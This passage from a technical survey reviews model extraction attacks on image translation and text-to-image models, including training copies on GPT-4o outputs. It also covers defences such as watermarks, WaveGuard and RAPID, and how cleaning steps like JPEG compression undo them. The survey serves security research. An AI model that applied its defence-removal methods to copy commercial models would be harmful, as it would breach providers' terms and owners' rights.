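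Chen and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Private training raised their PGGAN's FID only from 14.86 to 15.63. FID doesn't measure privacy, though, and a large ε does little harm to image quality because it gives only a weak guarantee. They also had up to 20,000 faces to train on. Each record has less influence in a larger set, so the same guarantee requires less noise.

A copy of a private generator protects single records at least as well as the original, as long as the attacker has no other access to those records. Training the copy is a computation on the original's pictures, and no such computation can weaken the privacy guarantee.

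Hu and Pang suggest differential privacy as a future defence against accuracy extraction, but it would not protect against this attack directly. Accuracy extraction targets the distribution, and a feature shared by thousands of faces stays in the model no matter which single face the owner leaves out. Private training would hinder the attack mainly by making the target's pictures worse, which would also affect paying customers.

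## Copying image translation models

An image translation model takes a picture and returns a changed version of it. Some turn a photograph into a painting or a selfie into a cartoon, while others sharpen a blurred or low-resolution picture. The attacker chooses the input, as with a classifier, but gets back a picture instead of a label. Hu and Pang's attack on GANs can't be applied directly because it trains the copy on outputs alone, and a copied translation model has to give the right output for each input.

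Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) presented the first extraction attack on image translation models in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*. The attacker knows what the target model does, but not its architecture or training data.

### Turning unpaired data into pairs

Many models that change a picture's style learn from unpaired pictures. Monet never painted most of the scenes in a photo collection, so the owner trains on a set of photographs and a separate set of paintings. CycleGAN, a common design, uses two generators. $G_1$ turns a photograph *x* into a painting, and $G_2$ turns a painting *y* into a photograph. Each has its own discriminator, and a further loss penalises changes after a round trip:

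$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|G_2(G_1(x))-x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|G_1(G_2(y))-y\|_1$$

Without this penalty, $G_1$ could turn a photograph of a bridge into a convincing Monet of a haystack.

The attacker has an easier task. Each query gives a photograph *x* and the target's version of it, *F(x)*, which form a matched pair. The attacker can therefore train a Pix2Pix model, a simpler design that needs pairs and has only one generator *G* and one discriminator. Its loss adds a direct comparison to the usual GAN loss:

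$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\|F(x)-G(x)\|_1$$

The second term compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, and λ sets its weight. The owner could not use such a term because they had no correct painting for any photograph. The attacker also never needs the paintings that define the style, which Szyller and colleagues assume the owner keeps secret.

They tested the attack on three tasks:

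| Task | Target and its training data | Copy and the attacker's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph to Monet | CycleGAN; 6,287 photographs and a separate set of Monet paintings | Pix2Pix; 14,034 photographs of landscapes and cities |
| Selfie to anime | UGATIT; 3,400 selfies and 3,400 anime faces | Pix2Pix; 162,770 celebrity photographs from CelebA |
| Super-resolution | SRGAN; 800 pairs of low- and high-resolution pictures | SRResNet; 2,650 low-resolution pictures |

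UGATIT resembles CycleGAN but adds a component that picks out the most important parts of a picture. The public website Selfie2Anime used this model, but the site's terms restricted reverse engineering, so Szyller and colleagues trained their own target model from the published design and data. The super-resolution target makes pictures four times as wide and four times as tall. It already learned from matched pairs, so extraction doesn't simplify the task in the same way.

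### Why the anime copy scored both 19.67 and 106.63

For the two style tasks, Szyller and colleagues measured FID on the owner's test photographs and on an outside collection that neither model had trained on. The accuracy distance here is between the copy's pictures and real Monet paintings or anime faces.

| Task | Test photographs | Target to real style | Fidelity distance (copy to target) | Accuracy distance (copy to real style) |
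|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Owner's, 751 | 58.05 | 42.86 | 61.62 |
| Monet | Outside, 4,319 | 49.59 | 15.38 | 53.99 |
| Anime | Owner's, 100 | 69.02 | 106.63 | 108.68 |
| Anime | Outside, 13,233 | 56.06 | 19.67 | 69.42 |

Measured by FID, the anime copy appears close to its target on the 13,233 outside photographs but very far from it on the owner's 100. Part of the gap comes from the size of the owner's set, because FID estimates how 2,048 features vary together and 100 pictures are far too few for that. Differences between individual pictures, such as hairstyle or eye colour, also average out over the larger set but not over the smaller one.

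Sample size can't explain the whole gap. The target's pictures also came from those 100 selfies, and its distance to real anime faces was only 13 points higher there than on the outside photographs, compared with 39 points higher for the copy. The copy therefore seems to do worse on selfies like those the target trained on, probably because it learned from photographs of celebrities. The outside collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, also consists largely of photographs of public figures, so it is an easier test for the copy.

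The Monet copy does not have this weakness. Its distance to real Monets stays within 5 points of the target model's on both test sets, although its fidelity distance also rises on the smaller one.

FID also ignores which input produced which output, so a copy that gave every person somebody else's anime face would get a perfect score. Super-resolution avoids this problem because each enlarged picture can be compared with the original. Szyller and colleagues used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255 is

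$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. A typical error of 25.5 gives 20 decibels and an error of 2.55 gives 40, so higher is better.

Compared with the original high-resolution pictures, the target's output scored 24.67 decibels on the owner's test set and the copy's scored 23.24, so the copy's typical error was about 18 per cent larger. On outside pictures, the target scored 22.59 and the copy 18.13, so the copy's error was two-thirds larger. Szyller and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, which fits the results on the owner's test set better than those on outside pictures.

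### What 125 people thought

Automatic scores may not match what people notice, so Szyller and colleagues asked 125 volunteers to rate the style transfers. For each task, participants rated 20 pairs of a photograph and its styled version. The target model produced ten of the styled versions, and the copy produced the other ten. A rating of 5 meant the result looked very much like a Monet of that scene or an anime character of that person, and 1 meant no resemblance.

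| Task | Target's mean rating | Copy's mean rating | Smallest limit within which the models count as equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 3.20 | 2.91 | 0.38 points |
| Anime | 3.11 | 3.08 | 0.11 points |

The difference was statistically significant for Monet but not for anime. A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, since the study may have collected too few ratings to detect a difference. The study therefore added an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and check whether the ratings rule out anything larger in either direction. Szyller and colleagues chose 0.3 standard deviations, about half a point on the five-point scale, and both copies passed.

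The Monet result depends on the choice of limit. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, about a third of a point, the Monet copy would have failed and the anime copy would still have passed. Ten pictures per model is also a small sample, so an unlucky selection could lower a model's average.

Participants rated the pictures one at a time, without comparing the two models' versions of the same photograph. The study is therefore evidence that the copies were about as good as their targets, but not that they produced the same images. Some faces from the copy of the anime model had clearly different features from the target's but were just as convincing.

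### Fewer queries

Szyller and colleagues repeated the attacks with random samples of 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the attacker's pictures. The Monet copy stopped improving at 75 per cent, or about 10,500 queries, and the anime copy at 50 per cent, or about 81,000. The super-resolution copy was still improving when all the pictures were used.

Below those points, quality fell quickly. With half of the Monet queries, the copy's accuracy distance on outside photographs was 71.42, compared with 53.99 for the full set. Mirroring each pair gave the attacker more training data without more queries. This improved the weaker copies by roughly 5 per cent but did not help copies that had already stopped improving. Cutting out random parts of the pictures made the anime copies 15 to 20 per cent worse, perhaps because the model needs the whole face.

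Szyller and colleagues put the cost of the attack at about $1,250 for the anime model, $160 for Monet and $50 for super-resolution, based on OpenAI's 2023 price of 1.6 cents per picture. They call this an upper bound because the price was for a much larger text-to-image model. But *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists image translation services that charged up to 9 cents per picture. At that price the anime attack would cost about $7,200, so it is worth reducing the number of queries.

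### When the attacker's pictures differ from the owner's

Mi and colleagues studied the mismatch that probably hurt the anime copy. Their main example is a CycleGAN that turns horses into zebras. The owner trained it mostly on photographs of horses in the wild, while the attacker's 2,623 pictures also included statues and paintings of horses. The target often failed to put proper stripes on these, and these failed outputs became part of the copy's training data.

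Mi and colleagues call such pairs noise, which is true if the attacker wants a working zebra converter. But if the attacker wants an exact replica, a statue without stripes correctly records what the target does, although it reveals little about how the target treats ordinary horses.

Attackers who copy classifiers often handle mismatched data by searching for better queries. Mi and colleagues argue that the image a translation model returns gives little guidance on which query to send next, so they changed how the copy trains instead.

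The first change is a penalty on errors in fine detail, where GANs tend to be weakest. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a coarse version and three sets of details: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. In the simplest such transform, if two neighbouring pixels have brightness 10 and 6, the coarse version stores their average, 8, and the details record that they differ from it by 2. If the copy produces 8 and 8 for the same pixels, the average is right but the detail is missing.

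With *H* standing for the detail part, *F* for the target and *G* for the copy, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{o}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|H(G(x))-H(F(x))\|_1$$

where $L_{\text{o}}$ is the copy's ordinary loss. Mi and colleagues raised α gradually during training, to 0.15 for style transfer and 0.25 for super-resolution, so that the penalty would not disrupt the rest of the loss.

The other change is sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that they adapted to GANs. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* with a low loss. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε:

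$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0 that rises to 0.25 within the distance ρ, while another has a loss of 0.10 that rises only to 0.11. Ordinary training favors the first set, while sharpness-aware training favors the second. The loss differs somewhat between the owner's kind of picture and the attacker's, so weights whose loss rises sharply nearby are likely to do worse when the pictures change.

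Each training step calculates the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and calculates the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one, but no extra queries.

Mi and colleagues compared their method with Szyller and colleagues' attack, using the same number of queries and the owner's test pictures:

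| Task and measure (FID) | Target | Szyller and colleagues' attack | Mi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra, accuracy distance | 63.08 | 115.09 | 82.63 |
| Horse to zebra, fidelity distance | – | 75.65 | 57.87 |
| Photograph to Van Gogh, accuracy distance | 109.78 | 112.31 | 110.00 |
| Photograph to Van Gogh, fidelity distance | – | 59.83 | 59.09 |

On zebras, the wavelet penalty alone lowered the accuracy distance to 100.69, and sharpness-aware training alone lowered it to 104.04. Together they produced a large reduction, greater than the sum of the two separate reductions.

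On the Van Gogh task, the older attack already came within 3 points of the target, which left little room for improvement. A second measure, the Kernel Inception Distance, also improved slightly on that task, but by less than its margin of error. In super-resolution, the PSNR between copy and target rose from 27.89 to 29.73 decibels, so the typical pixel error fell by about a fifth.

Using more queries sometimes improved the older attack nearly as much as better training did. When Mi and colleagues gave it 5,372 horse pictures, its accuracy distance fell to 86.88, close to the 82.63 that their own method reached with 2,623. For Van Gogh, however, doubling the queries from 2,000 to 4,000 made the older attack worse, raising its accuracy distance from 112.31 to 120.55. Paying for more queries may therefore be a waste of money when the pictures are badly matched.

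### Commercial cartoon services

Mi and colleagues also tested two commercial functions from Imglarger that turn faces into 2D or 3D cartoons, and one from Baidu AI Cloud that turns landscapes into cartoons. They used 2,000 pictures to copy each one and measured the copies on 150 to 200 others. Because they didn't have the companies' training data, they could report only fidelity distances.

| Service | Szyller and colleagues' attack | Mi and colleagues' attack |
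|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2D | 63.20 | 59.61 |
| Faces, 3D | 60.89 | 51.67 |
| Landscapes | 68.55 | 64.65 |

Mi and colleagues conclude that such services are extremely vulnerable, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The copies picked up the cartoon styles, and the newer method did better on all three, but distances of 52 to 65 still allow for visible differences, although the small test sets push these scores up. Mi and colleagues did not ask people to rate the results, so it is hard to tell whether customers would accept the copies as a replacement. They withheld the code for these tests from general release.

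### Copying from a single picture

An attacker can copy some image translation models using a single input and its output. Spingarn and Michaeli (2024), in *Imitating the Functionality of Image-to-Image Models Using a Single Example*, trained copies this way, sometimes with a pair taken from a company's website or a figure in a scientific paper. With a published pair, the attacker sends no queries. Training minimises the squared difference between the copy's output and the target model's, and takes minutes.

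Copying works because many image translation models process a picture piece by piece. A denoiser computes each pixel mostly from its surroundings. For several denoisers, Spingarn and Michaeli found that anything more than about 25 pixels away had almost no influence. A 512 by 512 pixel picture contains about 214,000 overlapping patches of 50 by 50 pixels, and each patch is in effect a training example.

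The same picture is not enough to train a good model from scratch. Spingarn and Michaeli explain the difference with a cubic polynomial, which has four coefficients. Copying a finished cubic takes only four points because its outputs contain no noise, whereas fitting one to noisy measurements gets closer with every new measurement but never becomes exact. Equation-solving attacks on logistic regression work for the same reason. For the simplest translation model, a single linear filter, they cite a proof that one picture almost always determines the filter if the picture has at least as many pixels as the filter has weights.

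They began with medical software, including two commercial tools from Visiopharm, one that marks cell nuclei and one that detects tumours. They also copied models that show how a tissue sample would look with a different dye. The copies reached at least 31 decibels, which means a typical error of about 7 or less on the 0-to-255 scale. That minimum is close to, but below, the 34.15 decibels that Spingarn and Michaeli later required for success. When they had only one example, they trained on one half of the picture and tested on the other, which is an easier test than a new tissue sample.

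The method works best when the target does the same thing to every picture. With one example of 320 by 480 pixels, a copy of the denoiser SwinIR matched its output at 38.97 decibels when all pictures had the same amount of noise, but at only 32.25 when the amount varied. Deblurring was even harder to copy, because the direction and strength of motion blur change from picture to picture. A copy of one deblurring model reached 22.35 decibels with one small example and 31.59 with the full training set, which still fell short of success.

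Models trained with a discriminator were also harder to copy. The denoiser SCUNet has two versions that differ mainly in whether their training included a discriminator. The copy of the version trained without one reached 34.13 decibels, compared with 28.11 for the copy of the other version. Spingarn and Michaeli suggest that models trained with a discriminator change their output more abruptly when the input changes slightly, so copying them takes more examples.

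Differences between the training and test pictures mattered less for super-resolution than in the zebra experiment. Copies of a super-resolution model passed the threshold even when the training example came from a different photo collection than the test pictures. Edges and textures look much alike across photos at the scale of a small patch. The example still needs variety, since a copy trained on a blue-grey picture of an aeroplane did badly on other colours.

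These results probably don't extend to the anime model. Drawing an anime face requires information about the whole head, so one selfie provides closer to one example than 200,000. All of Szyller and colleagues' target models were also trained with discriminators.

### Why the defences failed

Szyller and colleagues adapted defences built for other kinds of model, and none of them worked. They started with DAWN, a watermarking method that makes a classifier give wrong labels to a small share of each customer's queries and records those labels. If a suspect model later gives the same wrong labels, the owner has evidence of copying.

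A translation model returns no labels, so Szyller and colleagues tried to watermark its output by altering 0.5 per cent of the returned pictures, either blurring them, removing their colour or adding text. Traces of these changes appeared in the copy's output during the first five to ten passes through the training data, then vanished, probably because the altered pictures contradicted the other 99.5 per cent of the data. A classifier can memorise an odd label for one image, but a translation model learns a general rule for changing pictures.

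They also tried the hidden fingerprint of Yu and colleagues, which Hu later tested on copied GANs. They added the fingerprint to every picture the target returned. The network that inserted it either broke down and produced random pixels, or left no fingerprint that the detector could find. The method failed before any copying took place, so the test doesn't show whether a working fingerprint would have passed to the copy.

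The third defence was adversarial noise, meant to poison the copy's training. For each picture, the owner calculates noise that misleads the target's own discriminator, hoping it will also mislead the copy's. It didn't, and the copy trained normally. Such noise exploits the weaknesses of a particular network, and the attacker had trained a different one. An owner could aim the noise at several designs at once, but would have to train a GAN for each, and the attacker could still switch to another design. The pixel-by-pixel comparison in Pix2Pix may also have helped the attacker, since it trains the copy even when the discriminator is misled.

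Szyller and colleagues ruled out query monitors such as PRADA without testing them, because their attacker sends only ordinary photographs.

Spingarn and Michaeli tried two simpler defenses. A visible watermark ruined the copies, but leaving the marked area out of the training loss restored most of their quality. JPEG compression at a common setting lowered the copies' PSNR by less than 4 decibels in most cases, and by 6.6 at most. Much stronger compression prevented copying but also made the pictures useless to customers.

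Noise can even hurt the owner more than the copier. In *Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation*, Hu, Zheng and Lyu (2025) found that strong adversarial changes cut their super-resolution target's similarity score from 0.83 to 0.09 (identical pictures score 1), while copies still scored between 0.71 and 0.83. Plain random noise hurt both about equally. The paper's own defence leaves the final picture untouched and distorts the internal values that a copy might train on, so it does not protect against an attacker who trains only on the pictures, as in all the attacks above.

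Researchers have also designed watermarks for image translation models, using a separate network to mark every output, and reported that several survive copying. But in *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering*, An, Hua and colleagues (2025) removed two such watermarks in all their tests with only query access. An attacker could use this method to clean the pictures before training a copy on them. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image translation models can also remove protective noise.

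### Editors that follow written instructions

Newer image translation models also take a written instruction, such as a request to change the background. In *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o image model to build a public collection of more than 1.5 million edits, each with an instruction, a source picture and a result. They present it as a resource for open research, not as an attack, but training a model on it uses the same technique as extraction.

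Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an open editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, on the collection. Its score on GEdit-EN, a benchmark that uses AI models to score edits out of 10, rose from 6.26 to 7.24, close to GPT-4o's 7.49. They also replaced the part of the editor that reads instructions, so the data does not account for the whole gain. A cleaner comparison used an older FLUX model and an existing set of edits. Replacing only the edited images in that set with GPT-4o's raised the model's score from 4.93 to 5.98.

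The new editor is a strong competitor to GPT-4o but not a faithful copy. It scored 5.45 on changing text in pictures, against GPT-4o's 8.45, and did worse on this task than it had before fine-tuning. On edits involving motion, it beat GPT-4o by 7.75 to 5.41. On another benchmark, it was better than GPT-4o at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, a skill the original FLUX editor already had. When an attacker starts from a capable model, the copy keeps many of that model's strengths and weaknesses.

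*Pico-Banana-400K* (2025) describes a similar public collection made with Google's Nano-Banana editor. Anyone who trains on these collections gets matched pairs from a commercial model without querying it, so per-customer query limits cannot stop this.

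## Copying text-to-image diffusion services

A text-to-image service turns a written prompt into a picture. To copy one, an attacker sends it prompts, saves each prompt with the resulting picture, and trains an openly available image model on the pairs. The attacker aims to imitate the service, not to recover the training images its model may have memorised.

Most of the open models that attackers start from are latent diffusion models, which work like the diffusion models described earlier but on compressed pictures. A VAE encoder *E* compresses the picture *x* into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent. The denoising network works on that grid, and a decoder *D* turns the result back into a picture. Stable Diffusion compresses the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 picture into a latent of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

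The attacker trains the copy with the usual diffusion loss. The target's picture *x* serves as the training image, and the prompt *p* is an extra input:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, p)\|^2, \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,E(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The attacker draws the noise ε afresh at each training step, and doesn't need to know what noise the service started from.

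Retraining the whole network is rarely necessary. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

### What is left to steal

Hu and Pang's GAN copies started from random weights and had to learn what a face looks like from the target's pictures. A copy that starts from Stable Diffusion can already draw faces, churches and most other things, so it can learn only what the target does better or differently, such as drawing in a certain style, following prompts more closely or producing legible text.

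Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, tested a very simple case of this. Their target is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model, fine-tuned on four to six works by one artist. The copy starts from the same open model without that fine-tuning and trains on the target's pictures for 400 steps. It only has to learn the artist's style, since the two models start out the same in every other respect.

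A good copy is therefore weak evidence of a successful theft, because most of its quality may come from the public model it started from. Comparing the copy with that public model is a better test.

### Public collections of GPT-4o's pictures

Researchers have collected pictures from commercial services on a large scale, mostly publicly. A 2026 survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, calls harvesting the outputs of closed models "a rapidly dominant paradigm" for building training data. The collections of edited pictures described in the previous section are examples. Other collections also include pictures made from a prompt alone, and several were built from the outputs of GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI released in 2025.

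In *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 45,000 pictures made from prompts and 46,000 edits, and used both sets to fine-tune Janus-Pro, an open model that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Training took six hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting model, Janus-4o, scored 0.80 on GenEval, compared with the 0.76 they measured for the original Janus-Pro. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the objects, colours, numbers and positions specified in the prompt.

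That gain is uncertain, because *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists the original Janus-Pro at 0.80, the same score as the fine-tuned version. The editing result is stronger, and it shows that copying can add a skill the starting model lacked. Janus-Pro could not edit pictures at all, but after the fine-tuning it scored 3.26 on an editing benchmark, slightly above open editors trained on a million or more examples.

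Ye and colleagues built a larger collection of about 179,000 GPT-4o samples and used it to fine-tune Bagel, another open model. The last two tests in the table are scored out of 10.

| Test | Bagel | Bagel after fine-tuning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GenEval++ (harder prompts) | 0.371 | 0.679 | 0.739 |
| Imagine-Bench (impossible objects) | 6.20 | 7.80 | 8.56 |
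| OmniContext (combining several pictures) | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 |

On the last three tests, fine-tuning closed between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gap to GPT-4o. Part of the gain probably comes from training on prompts similar to those in the tests. Ye and colleagues wrote 68,000 of their prompts from templates that vary colour, position, number and size, which GenEval and GenEval++ also check. They designed GenEval++ and Imagine-Bench themselves, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored the results.

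The choice of prompts matters as well as the number of pictures. When Ye and colleagues trained Bagel on the ShareGPT-4o-Image collection instead, its GenEval score rose only from 0.820 to 0.838. They think this is because many of that collection's prompts describe ordinary photographs, which Bagel had already been trained on in huge numbers. Their own prompts describe things that photographs rarely show, such as a train made of playing cards or exactly eight red apples. An attacker who knows what the starting model does badly can choose prompts that target those weaknesses.

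They also avoided copying some of the target's errors by rewriting prompts to match the images. If GPT-4o drew three watches when the prompt asked for four, they changed the prompt to say three and kept the image, so the copy learned from a correct example. This favours accuracy over fidelity, as defined earlier, and may help explain how the fine-tuned Bagel scored higher than GPT-4o on GenEval.

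In *OpenGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe a third collection, with 80,000 samples in 51 categories, including scientific illustrations. The largest relative gains they report among four open models are 18 per cent on editing and 13 per cent on GenEval.

None of these projects reports how closely the copy's images match GPT-4o's for the same prompts. Their results show that the open models improved and came close to GPT-4o on some tests, but not that they became replicas.

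Some developers avoid training on other models' outputs. *Z-Image* (2025), which describes an open model trained only on real-world data, warns that such training can accumulate errors and make pictures more alike. A comparison in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) suggests that it isn't always necessary. In a test of long passages of text inside pictures, Z-Image scored 0.935 in English and 0.936 in Chinese, while GPT-Image 1, the version of GPT-4o's generator that OpenAI sells to developers, scored 0.956 and 0.619.

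A collection also goes out of date. On a broader benchmark in *LLaDA-Image*, GPT-Image 1 scored 54.07, while its successor GPT-Image 2 scored 64.69. Anyone who trains on pictures from 2025 is learning from a superseded generator and would need new pictures to keep up.

### What the providers' terms forbid

*RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google's Gemini, Midjourney and Stability AI all have terms against using their outputs or interfaces to reverse-engineer a model, develop a competing service or train a competing model. The GPT-4o collections are presented as resources for open research, and it is debatable whether an academic model counts as a competitor. The terms are also an agreement with the customer who made the queries, so somebody who downloads the pictures from a public collection may never have accepted them.

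Providers can also try to make the pictures less useful for training. Two defences from 2026 do this by adding small changes that a viewer should hardly notice but that mislead the encoder of the model being trained.

Szyller and colleagues had tried a similar defense on image translation models, but it failed because the attacker's network differed from the one the noise was designed to mislead. Text-to-image services have an advantage because their attackers usually start from a public model, so the provider can download the same encoder and design the noise against it.

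### WaveGuard

Gao and colleagues call their defence WaveGuard. It is a separate network that processes each finished picture before the customer receives it.

1. The network receives the clean picture *x* and a fixed black-and-white image *m*, which is the same for every picture.
2. It separates coarse structure from fine detail with a wavelet transform, the tool that Mi and colleagues used to improve their copies. The coarse part helps preserve the layout, while the fine part helps the network place its changes along edges and textures.
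3. Its last layer produces a number *u* between −1 and 1 for each colour value. WaveGuard multiplies this by a limit ε and adds it to the picture, so $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon u$. With ε = 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

During training, the network learns to make the protected picture look like *m* to Stable Diffusion's encoder:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|E(\tilde{x}) - E(m)\|^2$$

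A second term penalises large changes. Training also applies random blurring and JPEG compression to the pictures, so that the protection is more likely to survive them. After training, protecting a picture takes a single pass through the network.

Gao and colleagues tested WaveGuard on the styles of 28 artists, including Claude Monet and Edvard Munch. They compared it with Mist and CosAttack, which optimise each picture separately, and with AdvWM, another single-pass network. All four had the same limit of 8/255. The style score, CSD, measures how similar the copy's style is to the target's, so a lower score means better protection. PSNR compares the protected picture with the clean one, and higher is better.

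| Defence | PSNR (decibels) | Style score of the copy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 | – |
| Mist | 33.1 | 0.460 | 20.4 |
| CosAttack | 30.5 | 0.539 | 17.7 |
| AdvWM | 34.6 | 0.628 | 0.030 |
| WaveGuard | 36.2 | 0.640 | 0.025 |

WaveGuard changed the pictures least and was the fastest, but on this measure it also protected them least. Mist would give much stronger protection to a provider that can spare 20 seconds per picture, with some loss of picture quality. The results also lack a score for a model that never trained on the artist's style, so it's hard to tell whether a copy that scores 0.640 has lost most of the style or still imitates it fairly well.

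The protection carried over to a copy that started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, although WaveGuard was trained only against version 1.5's encoder. The style score fell from 0.845 to 0.663, and to 0.582 when the limit was raised to 12/255.

### RAPID

Wang and colleagues built their defence, RAPID, into the target model to avoid the delay that older methods cause. Glaze, Nightshade and PhotoGuard each took about two minutes to work out the changes to a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a cruder one-step method took 4.5 seconds. RAPID adds no delay because it replaces the decoder, which has to run for every picture anyway. WaveGuard took 0.025 seconds on smaller pictures, so a separate network may also be fast enough.

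The provider prepares the new decoder in advance:

1. Generate pictures with the service's own model, using 5,000 prompts, and encode them as latents.
2. Decode each latent twice, once with the original decoder to get a clean picture $x_r$, and once with the decoder in training to get a protected picture $x_p$.
3. Pass both pictures through a surrogate encoder $E_s$, which stands in for the attacker's, and adjust the new decoder so that the two resulting latents move apart.
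4. Turn the protected picture's latent back into a picture with the surrogate's decoder $D_s$, and push its colours away from those of the clean picture.
5. Penalise any visible difference between $x_p$ and $x_r$ beyond a set threshold.

The loss combines these aims:

$$L = 1000\,L_{\text{vis}} - \tfrac{10}{11}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(E_s(x_p), E_s(x_r)\big) - \tfrac{1}{11}\,\Delta E\big(D_s(E_s(x_p)), x_r\big)$$

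Here $L_{\text{vis}}$ is the penalty for visible differences, and Δ*E* is a standard measure of how different two colours look to people. The large weight on the first term keeps the pictures acceptable to customers.

WaveGuard pulls every picture toward one fixed image, whereas RAPID pushes each picture away from its own clean version. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed target is too hard for a decoder to reach, because a single small change to its weights has to work for every picture. In support, they report that the latents moved by 29 to 63 units when they trained decoders with the older methods' aims, compared with 104 for RAPID.

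Step 4 is needed because much of the change to the latent can disappear when the surrogate turns it back into a picture. A decoder trained only to move the latent moved it by 115 units, but the colour difference in the resulting picture was 2.8, compared with 7.2 for RAPID.

### An uneven effect on the copies

Wang and colleagues tested RAPID with four target models and four kinds of picture: animal faces, human faces, landscapes and Pokémon. In each test, the attacker collected 500 pictures and used LoRA to fine-tune the open model SSD. The table gives the results for animal faces from the AFHQ dataset. QAlign rates picture quality automatically, and its best score is 5. For both scores, the first figure is for a copy trained on ordinary pictures and the second is for a copy trained on protected pictures.

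| Target | FID of the copy | QAlign of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 40.14 → 48.67 | 3.02 → 1.84 |
| PixArt | 60.13 → 132.62 | 3.10 → 1.59 |
| SDXL | 50.45 → 75.09 | 3.61 → 1.64 |
| Shuttle 3 | 62.59 → 120.37 | 3.56 → 1.50 |

RAPID more than doubled the copy's FID when the target was PixArt but raised it by only a fifth when the target was SSD. QAlign fell sharply in all four cases. FID is less reliable than QAlign here because 500 pictures are too few to estimate it well. The table has no FID for the original SSD, which suggests that SSD's own pictures are the reference set. If so, FID measures how far training moved the copy from its starting point rather than how close it came to the target.

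The copy is always an SSD, so in the first row the attacker trains SSD on SSD's own pictures and has nothing to steal. Yet even without RAPID, this training lowered the model's QAlign score from 4.63 to 3.02. Training on ordinary pictures lowered the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of target and picture type. The unprotected copies may have picked up some of the target's style, but they nearly always generated worse images than the free model the attacker began with.

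The experiments therefore show that RAPID spoils training, but not that it protects a valuable ability from a competent attacker. A better test would start with an attack that works, such as fine-tuning Bagel on GPT-4o's pictures, and measure how much RAPID reduces the gain.

### Cleaning the pictures before training

An attacker who suspects a defence can process the pictures first. The table shows how this affected each defence, using WaveGuard's style score and RAPID's QAlign score for animal faces with PixArt as the target. In both columns, a higher number means a more successful copy.

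| What the attacker does | WaveGuard, style score | RAPID, QAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on unprotected pictures | 0.859 | 3.10 |
| Trains on protected pictures | 0.613 | 1.59 |
| Crops the edges | – | 1.87 |
| Blurs | 0.688 | – |
| Compresses as JPEG | 0.760 | 2.59 |
| Adds random noise | – | 2.74 |
| Re-encodes with another VAE | – | 2.39 |
| Adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 0.825 | – |

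JPEG compression, which any image program can apply, undid about 60 per cent of WaveGuard's effect and two-thirds of RAPID's. WaveGuard's training included compressed pictures, but this made almost no difference. The method in the last row, DiffPure, undid 86 per cent of WaveGuard's effect, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it substantially weakens the protection.

Cleaning the pictures with random noise recovered three-quarters of the loss in QAlign, and two other automatic scores, for human preference and visual appeal, returned almost to their unprotected levels. Wang and colleagues still describe RAPID as robust because no cleaning method brought QAlign fully back to 3.10. Instead of cleaning the pictures, the attacker can train the copy to tolerate small worst-case changes to its input. With this training, QAlign recovered only to 2.31, but FID fell from 132.62 to 66.47, close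 to the unprotected 60.13.

The choice of starting model also matters. Wang and colleagues found that protection designed against one encoder has limited effect on a model whose encoder is very different. Training the decoder against several encoders at once helped, but they show this only with sample pictures. Janus-Pro, which turns pictures into a sequence of discrete codes, differs even more from the diffusion models in these tests.

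Mixing clean pictures from elsewhere with the protected ones helps the attacker less than one might expect. With RAPID, QAlign still fell to 2.54 when only a fifth of the training pictures were protected. With WaveGuard, protecting five of ten pictures damaged the style score almost as much as protecting all ten, though protecting two had little effect.

### Watermarks that survive training

Hu tested for stolen GANs by looking for traces that copying happens to leave, whereas a watermark is a signal the provider adds on purpose. A watermark is useful as evidence of copying only if it also appears in new pictures from a model trained on marked ones. Researchers call this property radioactivity.

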